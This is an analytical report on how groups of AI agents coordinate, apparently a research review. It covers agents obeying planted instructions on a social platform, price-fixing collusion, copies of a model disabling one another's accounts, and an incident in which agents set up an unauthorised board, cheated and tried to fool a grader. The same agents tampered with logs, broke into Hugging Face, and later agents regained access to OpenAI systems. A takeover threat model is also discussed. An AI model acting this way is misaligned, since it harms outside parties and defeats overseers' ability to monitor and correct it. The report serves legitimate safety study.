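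Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, a Swedish business report, describes an example from outside the laboratory. A volunteer group was investigating agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to fetch data from a Chinese map service. The group hid a tip about a free AI service in its preliminary findings, and the agents then sent messages to the service's mailbox, which the group controlled. Tencent later confirmed that the activity came from its evaluation of an outside company's model. The agents acted on a stranger's text, but nothing in the report suggests that they passed the tip to anyone else.

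### Is this the real lesson of the platforms?

*When Agents Talk* argues that the danger on Moltbook comes from people exploiting agents' trust rather than from agents developing malicious intent. A few people can affect the behaviour of many agents at once this way, often without the owners knowing. On this view, early commentators mistook a security problem for the beginnings of a conspiracy.

This view has a lot in its favour. It assumes nothing about what agents want, and it fits the evidence that malicious posts were common on Moltbook and that some current models obey hostile strangers in tests. It also suggests precautions owners can take now. De Lucena advises keeping secret keys where the agent can't reach them and treating anything a model can read as potentially public, which limits the damage even when the agent is fooled.

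This is harder to fix than an ordinary security problem. A conventional computer worm usually exploits a programming error, and it can't spread that way once developers fix the error. Agents can follow harmful instructions because they read text and work out what to do about it, which is also what makes them useful. GPT-6.1-Sol's record suggests that developers can train models to be more suspicious, but they also want agents that work well in teams. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message one another and encouraging them to pursue goals together. The article asks whether agents trained this way could be tricked into working against their users when they meet strangers' agents on the open internet. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, and such a test would be a natural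 extension of AE Studio's experiment.

The focus on malicious people is also too narrow, because agents can come up with harmful ideas themselves. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents mathematical conjectures to prove, along with a message board, private messages and a shared library. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that some agents found a way to cheat within an hour, without an outsider planting the idea, and that the method spread through the library and messages. Other agents then used the same channels to expose false proofs, warn their peers and organise boycotts. Such warnings lower p, so the channels that spread the cheat also helped agents resist it. However, these agents had a reason to pass on a shortcut because they shared a task, and the personal assistants on Moltbook usually have no such reason.

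When agents do copy bad behaviour, it can be hard to tell how much their peers' example influenced them. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the strength of this effect as unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its readers were unusually receptive. A rate of copying measured among them would be too high for agents in general.

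The security argument is therefore a good account of the best-documented danger on Moltbook in early 2026, though there is much stronger evidence that agents were exposed to malicious instructions and obeyed them than that they passed them on from one agent to the next. The argument is weaker as a reason not to worry about coordination, because a count of malicious posts doesn't measure how well agents would work together if they had a reason to, and an instruction that spreads widely enough could give them one.

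## How well do groups of agents coordinate when they are given a task?

Agents on Moltbook rarely share a purpose, so it is hard to judge whether a discussion there succeeded. When researchers give a group of agents a task, the agents have a common aim and the researchers can score the result. They can also give the same task to a single agent, or to agents that can't communicate, to see what the group gained or lost by working together.

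Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of such experiments. The agents in each run were usually copies of one of Anthropic's own Claude models.

### Searching for software flaws

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents decided where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

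When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group also used about four times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which largely determine its cost.

| Measure | Group with a forum | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million | 4.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
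| The same, core directories only | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

The last row matters because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each program, while roughly half of the flaws the group found were in other code. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable when only flaws in core code are counted. That comparison is a little unfair to the group, which spent some of its tokens searching outside the core.

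Even the smaller gain may not come from communication, because the group was also freer to choose where to look. A cleaner comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom without a forum, but Anthropic doesn't report one. The forum probably still helped, since the agents built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the agents on the message board in the July 2026 attack also gained from exploits that others had shared.

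The group found more than half of the flaws that the independent agents found (12 of 21), and another 254 that the independent agents missed. Anthropic nonetheless describes the methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common.

This kind of search suits a group because the parts are separate. If one agent overlooks a flaw, the other agents' findings are still correct.

### Work in which the parts must fit together

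*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews research that found using a group of agents tends to help on tasks that split into independent parts and can hurt on tasks whose steps depend on one another. Anthropic had already advised in June 2025 that work with many dependencies between agents, such as most coding, was a poor fit for groups.

Its 2026 experiments tested this by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of edits that takes effect only after someone merges it into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few. The proposals often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they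 merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely by avoiding shared work. Anthropic measured sharing as the fraction of each file an agent worked on that others had written, so an agent that wrote 90 lines of a 100-line file would score 0.1 for that file. With these two models, the typical agent wrote nearly everything in the files it worked on, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files to a significant degree and still merged most of its changes.

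All the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to play, and their interfaces were confusing. A high merge rate is therefore evidence that the agents avoided or settled conflicts, but not that they made anything good together. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one the chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games, which would hold back a single agent as well. There was no single-agent version for comparison, so the poor results can't be attributed to coordination alone.

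### Making the same choice at the same time

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

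This is correlated behaviour, and it is mostly harmless when the agents are only choosing names. It does more damage when they draw on a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. A single agent can get more of its own jobs through by asking more often, but all of them reasoned this way and set up programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. This overwhelmed the system, though no agent intended that or needed to cooperate with another to cause it. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

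Agents also played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. In theory, their similarity could have helped them cooperate instead.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules for sharing a resource. This might prevent a flood of requests, but competing agents can also use such a forum to make agreements that harm everyone else.

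### Setting prices

Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Each agent paid the same wholesale cost. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In the simplest version, every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale cost is 10, there are 100 customers, and four sellers each charge 14. Each seller gets 25 customers and earns 100 a round. If one seller drops its price to 13.99, it gets all 100 customers and earns 399. In a game that lasts one round, every seller has this incentive to undercut the others, so competition pushes the price down almost to 10.

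A high price can last over many rounds, because each seller can be better off keeping it up, at customers' expense, if it expects undercutting to start a price war. If the others respond to the undercutter by charging 10 from then on, the undercutter earns 399 once and nothing afterwards. A seller that keeps to 14 along with the others has earned 400 after four rounds.

In the first round, one of the agents with a private channel pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round these agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They were told to maximise profit and came up with price-fixing themselves. This is collusion in the full sense, because the agents coordinated and customers would pay higher prices as a result.

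When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic considers this collusion too. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of tacit collusion. Identical sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, but close to cost. Copies of one model might also pick the same number without looking at the board. It matters more how far prices stayed above cost and how the agents reacted when one undercut the rest, but Anthropic's account of these runs includes neither. Researchers could test for collusion by forcing one agent to lower its price for a round and seeing whether the others retaliate and then return to the old price.

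### Pooling what each agent knows

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two good points about Ann, and each also knows a different good point about Ben. Each agent knows more good points about Ann, but together they know four about Ben and only two about Ann. They'll choose correctly only if they share what they alone know and the others take it seriously. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

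In 400 trials with each model, Anthropic gave problems like this to groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. If four voters flipped coins, the better option would get at least three votes in 31% of trials, so most models' groups did about as well as chance or worse. Human groups have a similar weakness, as they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

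Making agents trust every unusual claim would not be a solution, because they have to doubt a liar as well as believe a lone colleague who has the deciding fact. In another test, one agent made decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

Even when agents know which teammate is strongest on a question, they may not follow its advice. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory University and Apple, tested teams of four agents built on different models. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five tests, discussing each question for four rounds before voting. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member was strongest on the question.

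| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and his co-authors conclude that teams score 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when they know who the expert is. The "best member" can change from question to question. On Humanity's Last Exam, teams scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the 47.5% they would have scored by following a member with the right answer whenever there was one. No single model scored close to 47.5%, and on multiple-choice tests a member may be right by luck.

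The range of 6.3% to 41.1% also comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. Teams that did know had gaps of about 4% to 24% by the same calculation. Uninformed teams scored one or two points below the best single model on three tests, half a point below it on MMLU Pro and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Informed teams beat that model on four of the five tests. However, in practice nobody can tell a team which of its members is strongest on each new question, so the uninformed teams are the better guide to ordinary use.

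Pappu and colleagues found a much larger shortfall in tasks that psychologists have used with human groups. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and one agent on each team had the reasons behind NASA's ranking. The teams' rankings had about 80% more error than that expert's own ranking, whether or not the teams knew which agent was the expert. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low in the ranking. Another agent agreed that the expert's points were valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

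Teams did worse the more their members compromised in this way, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is. But these tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that were already old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Compromising did limit the damage when the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking. The result hardly changed, because the others averaged its bad advice away too. In the naming game, where agents could not compromise between two letters, a few stubborn agents could sometimes convert the rest.

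### When the agents' instructions conflict

In all these tasks except the pricing game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' goals were the same or at least did not conflict. Anthropic also gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks, assigning each to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours each with every model.

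Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own software as a rival's. Nobody had instructed them to attack anyone. Each was trying to finish an ordinary job that conflicted with another agent's.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in.

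In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, privately considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but a user might not welcome it, since the agents had agreed to drop a task without asking the person who set it.

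### Losing sight of the rules

A group can also do harm when its members share a goal and are trying to help. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 business tasks. The researchers came from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a research training programme.

In ten tasks, agents had to write a consultant's proposal for a situation based on a case in which a US agency had penalised a company. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%, and mentioned that its most profitable customers included poor households and minorities who often refinanced or paid late fees. In the researchers' example, a single agent refused to target these people and proposed fairer loans. A group of agents proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping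 records to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the standard for ethics. The software was scored on its results, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows the groups' average score minus the single agents' average.

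| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap between single agents and groups. When the researchers excluded refusals, the gap in consultancy with Opus 4.1 fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the grader's original seven-point scale. In a sample of 74, human raters also judged the groups' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the grader did (0.34 versus 0.43 on the 0-to-1 scale).

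Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what went wrong. A manager agent divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, left ethics out of their calculations. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve the plan. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but it approved the plan without comment.

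This explanation is plausible for the consultancy results. The software results may have a simpler cause, since those tasks are designed so that raising the business score tends to lower the ethics score. Groups tried a wider range of approaches to the sepsis problem than single agents, so they had more chances to find cheap and dangerous ones. A single agent that searched as widely might have found them too.

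The result also depends on the model. Groups running Sonnet 4 had a similar gap, but the researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its groups could barely function. Shen and colleagues claim only that good behaviour in a single agent sometimes doesn't carry over to a group of the same agents, and their evidence supports this.

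### What the 6.7% on Moltbook counts

The agents in these experiments were given a shared task. The most widely used estimate of how well agents cooperate without one comes from Moltbook. In *Governance by Design*, a proposal for governing societies of agents, Ruan (2026) reports that cooperative tasks there succeed 6.7% of the time and calls this rate modest but "statistically detectable".

The figure comes from *Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026), a study of the site's first three weeks. Among 60,045 threads on technical subjects, Yee and Sharma identified 164 (0.27%) in which enough agents took part for long enough to count as collaboration. They scored the quality of each collaboration from 0 to 1 and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Eleven of the 164 (6.7%) succeeded.

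The score consisted of 0.3 for the presence of code, 0.3 for the quality of the comments, 0.2 for the presence of tests and 0.2 for valid syntax. Nobody checked whether these threads solved a problem, so a thread with valid, tested code that had nothing to do with the question could reach 0.7. A thread in which an agent explained a working bug fix in one sentence would probably fail. The rate also depends on the cut-off, and would be 12.8% at 0.4 and 3.0% at 0.6.

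Ruan's phrase "statistically detectable" may come from the p-value of 0.057 beside the success rate in Yee and Sharma's abstract. That p-value is from a separate analysis, in which they tested whether features of a thread, such as the number of participants, predict success. Even that result falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Yee and Sharma also found that the 164 collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads without collaboration. They warn that harder problems may attract longer discussions with more agents, which would make collaboration look worse than it is. Their averages are also inconsistent. They report a mean score of 0.34 for the collaborative threads, but their averages of 0.68 for the 11 successes and 0.15 for the other 153 imply a mean of about 0.19.

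The 6.7% is therefore not comparable with the task experiments' results. The count of 164 threads is more useful because it suggests that sustained technical collaboration was rare on early Moltbook, though it could miss agents that learned from a thread without replying.

Scoring cooperation is difficult even in games with clear rules. *Fig* (2026) tracked which behaviours agents attempted and whether they succeeded in 2,642 episodes of play. Many attempts at cooperation failed because one agent offered to cooperate and the other did not. But in Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties, the automated judge counted only two of the 15 recorded cases of actual cooperation as successes, often because the cooperating player was later assassinated. Agents attempted exploitation less often, but it usually succeeded. This could be expected, since exploiting someone doesn't require their agreement.

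### Do better models coordinate better?

On the whole, newer models did better in Anthropic's experiments. They merged more of their code, more often saw through a source that lied, and more often made peace when their instructions conflicted. With Opus 4.5, groups behaved almost as ethically as single agents in two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues studied.

The progress is uneven, though. In the hidden-profile test, only Mythos 5 did much better than chance, so there is no steady trend for predicting the next model's score. In the news task, single agents and groups were both more careful with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them was as wide as before. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so they had already shown that they could win by force. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour in individual agents is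 enough for good coordination.

Newer models may also have improved for reasons other than general ability, such as more practice working alongside other agents. Anthropic changes its training with each model, and these comparisons can't separate the effects of ability and practice. They also reveal little about groups that mix models from several developers, as Moltbook does. Such groups might make fewer identical mistakes but have more trouble agreeing.

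Anthropic doesn't compare model generations in the pricing game, so it is unknown whether newer models collude more or less. It thinks that agents stop fighting over a shared program partly because they can foresee how the others will react. A seller needs the same foresight to keep a price high without an agreement. Hammond and his co-authors expected more capable agents to miscoordinate less but not necessarily to collude less. The coding results fit the prediction about miscoordination. Running the pricing game on successive models, with and without a private channel, would test the prediction about collusion.

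## What did the Hugging Face incident show about agents organising themselves?

In the experiments on group tasks, researchers put the agents together and usually gave them a forum. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents separately, but they found one another and set up an unauthorised message board. They broke out of their isolation, tried to deceive the program that would grade them, and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company.

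The fullest account of how the agents organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They examined the board's contents and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The researchers could often trace which agent had written a message and which agents had read it, which isn't possible with the public data from Moltbook.

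### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string that proves it succeeded. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task they had solved.

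On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but far fewer used it. Agents may have settled on one board by a convention like those in the naming game, since a board becomes more useful as more agents read it.

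By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in the test numbered at least 20,000, these senders made up at most 6% of them. Many of the others may never have found the board, so they didn't necessarily decline to join.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about the grader. On 10 July an agent posted a first way into the company's systems, and early the next morning the same agent found a way further in. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, with about 700 joining in total. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

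The group collapsed early on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group shut them down. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that such groups fall apart by themselves. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 founded the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The new agent set up several lines of research and assigned other agents to them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this successor "the new boss".

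That overstates the successor's control. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* puts the successor's total at 196, so other agents must have issued roughly 1,760 in the same periods. Other agents, including one called JAN183411, also led the attack on Hugging Face, and the successor apparently lost interest when the attack didn't turn up what it wanted.

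Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The share also counts any agent that received a single indirect assignment, even if it spent most of its time on something else.

Agents seem to have used the board mainly to share findings and ask for help, rather than to give orders. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages by their wording and found 37,386 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 that asked a question or made a request, and 3,810 that coordinated work. Some messages that assigned work may be in the other categories.

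### Rules for working together

The agents developed working rules for managing what they shared. They posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to object to a plan, and STOP to halt work. They also named an "owner" for particular jobs.

One team of agents had agreed that only the owner of a shared file could write to it. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, asking in its reasoning whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It checked how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to replacing the file, and went ahead when nobody vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked it.

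This is closer to a norm than the complaints about spam on Moltbook, because the agent held back from something it could easily have done and looked for a precedent. Agents also objected when others broke the rules. One found that another agent had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and decided to restore it and post a VETO. But there is little evidence of punishment, and agents often broke the rules. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause.

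Words like "hold" and "veto" are common in human teams, so the models probably knew them from training. The spread of personal mailboxes is better evidence that agents learned practices from one another. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. This may be correlated behaviour, since nearly all the agents ran on one model. But the second version then spread, and the transcripts include an agent that inspected another's inbox and copied its format, which is a case of one agent influencing another.

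### Risking a task for the group

Within hours of the board's founding, the agents had worked out how to get the correct answer to any task by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Agents that had already seen their answer called themselves "poisoned". Much of the group's later work, including the attack, was meant to get round this imagined check.

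Some of that work needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. Some recruiters applied pressure. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds. The first agent appears to have gone through with the experiment. An agent that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

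These experiments are the strongest evidence of coordination in the incident. A volunteer often gained nothing, because its run might end before the result was known, and the result was useful only to the agents that remained. The agents also divided into volunteers, recruiters and agents waiting for the results, which a thousand copies acting alike, without regard to one another, would not have done.

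The agents sacrificed less than it seems, though. A poisoned agent already expected to fail, so by its own estimate it had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, then withdrew shortly before finishing because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

The agents were also mistaken about what they were giving up. OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so any of them could have passed by submitting its answer. The group shared tens of thousands of messages without correcting this error, partly because an agent stopped running once it submitted and couldn't report its score.

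### Why agents joined, and what the reluctant ones did

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons they gave. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
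| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter cited an assignment, and about a fifth cited helping others. Most seem to have joined because the attack might help with a problem they all had, a less dramatic motive than the sacrifice described in press accounts. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and a chain of thought may not show what caused an action.

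Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Because the agent cited both the impossible task and its peers' actions, we can't tell from this statement whether it would have gone on alone.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". At times, agents even took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

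Other agents could reinforce an agent's caution or override it. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected had itself found the way into Hugging Face. In a different case, an agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent went ahead.

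No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it but decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. An agent that just leaves doesn't protect the people being attacked, so refusals by a few agents would be a weak safeguard unless those agents also had someone to tell.

### How far to trust the record

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts. By the second visit they had about 285, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200. To check how complete the final collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely sender for 6 more. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between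 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI limited their scope to seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or what the agents did after 13 July. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and also did most of the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied on the model's summaries, which contained errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they described. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they can't rule out that it lied. The message totals are fairly safe from this problem, since they come largely from searches for patterns of text. The figure of 700 attackers, the tracing of assignments and the reasons for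 joining depend much more on the model's judgement.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000.

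### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published on 26 August. They mostly agree about what happened but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most mainly wanted information about the grader. OpenAI comes closer to their view in its shorter public summary, where it says many agents already had the answer and kept going because of the imagined check.

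A solution to one task helps only the agents working on it, but a way to fool the grader would have helped every agent that was stuck. So if Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents with different tasks had a strong reason to work together.

The accounts also conflict over tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them small, obvious tests, in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither account makes this clear.

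OpenAI also describes the history, which the outside researchers were not allowed to investigate. Its agents first left messages for one another during training in May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it needed. Others found such notes and began to reply. The agents were using a message board again in late June. OpenAI wiped it on 6 July while repairing a security hole, but the agents had built two more by 8 July.

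OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. This is a fair description of the attack's scale but a poor one of the agents' communication, because they set up boards repeatedly over two months, on ordinary tasks as well as hacking ones.

These boards were not invented independently, either, because the internal model was in training while the first ones existed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and believes the model extended this habit to unofficial channels. Training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Nobody specified the organisation that emerged in July, but OpenAI's training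 made it more likely.

### A warning shot?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that the incident may be the clearest warning shot we ever get. In an essay quoted by Platformer, she writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is comparing the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved single agents editing a test or reading an answer file.

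Cotra worries that a similar group of agents could establish a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over how the company builds its next systems. She expects agents to be capable of establishing such an operation within about six months of the incident report, a period that has not yet ended.

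Cotra's 50% is her impression of how much of the distance to a takeover has been covered, not a probability, and the remaining steps may be different in kind. The July agents wanted to pass a test, and they became less interested in Hugging Face partly because they learned nothing useful about the grader from the attack. A takeover of the kind Cotra describes would need agents with a goal that extends well beyond their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues also found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, though their search could have missed subtler cases.

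On the other hand, the agents hardly needed to hide. OpenAI's responders had noticed a board on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. The new boards appeared on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't act on the agents' activity until an alert on 19 July. That same day, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's own systems. As on the German wikis, the record outlasted the agents that wrote it, so later agents could continue a project.

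OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tuned its monitors with hindsight for the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

Other commentators see an engineering failure. Newport, writing in July before the details of the board were public, argued that language models are unpredictable and that OpenAI hadn't been careful enough, and dismissed malicious intent as nonsensical. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". ndurner, in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, points out that programmers value coding agents for the same persistence this agent showed, but warns that gaming a test is exactly the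 kind of behaviour in which a less controllable successor would go unnoticed.

Agents can collude without wishing to harm anyone, and these writers are probably right that the agents had no wish to harm Hugging Face. The agents adjusted their actions to one another's, and an outside company was broken into as a result. Scientific American described the damage first disclosed as limited to some credentials and internal datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

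### Near-identical agents with the same problem

A better objection to Cotra's reading is that the conditions were unusually favourable to cooperation. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, so they wrote in the same style and could quickly use one another's notes. The founder and its successor also had the same task. But similarity alone doesn't explain the cooperation, because copies of one model soon sabotaged each other when Anthropic gave them conflicting tasks.

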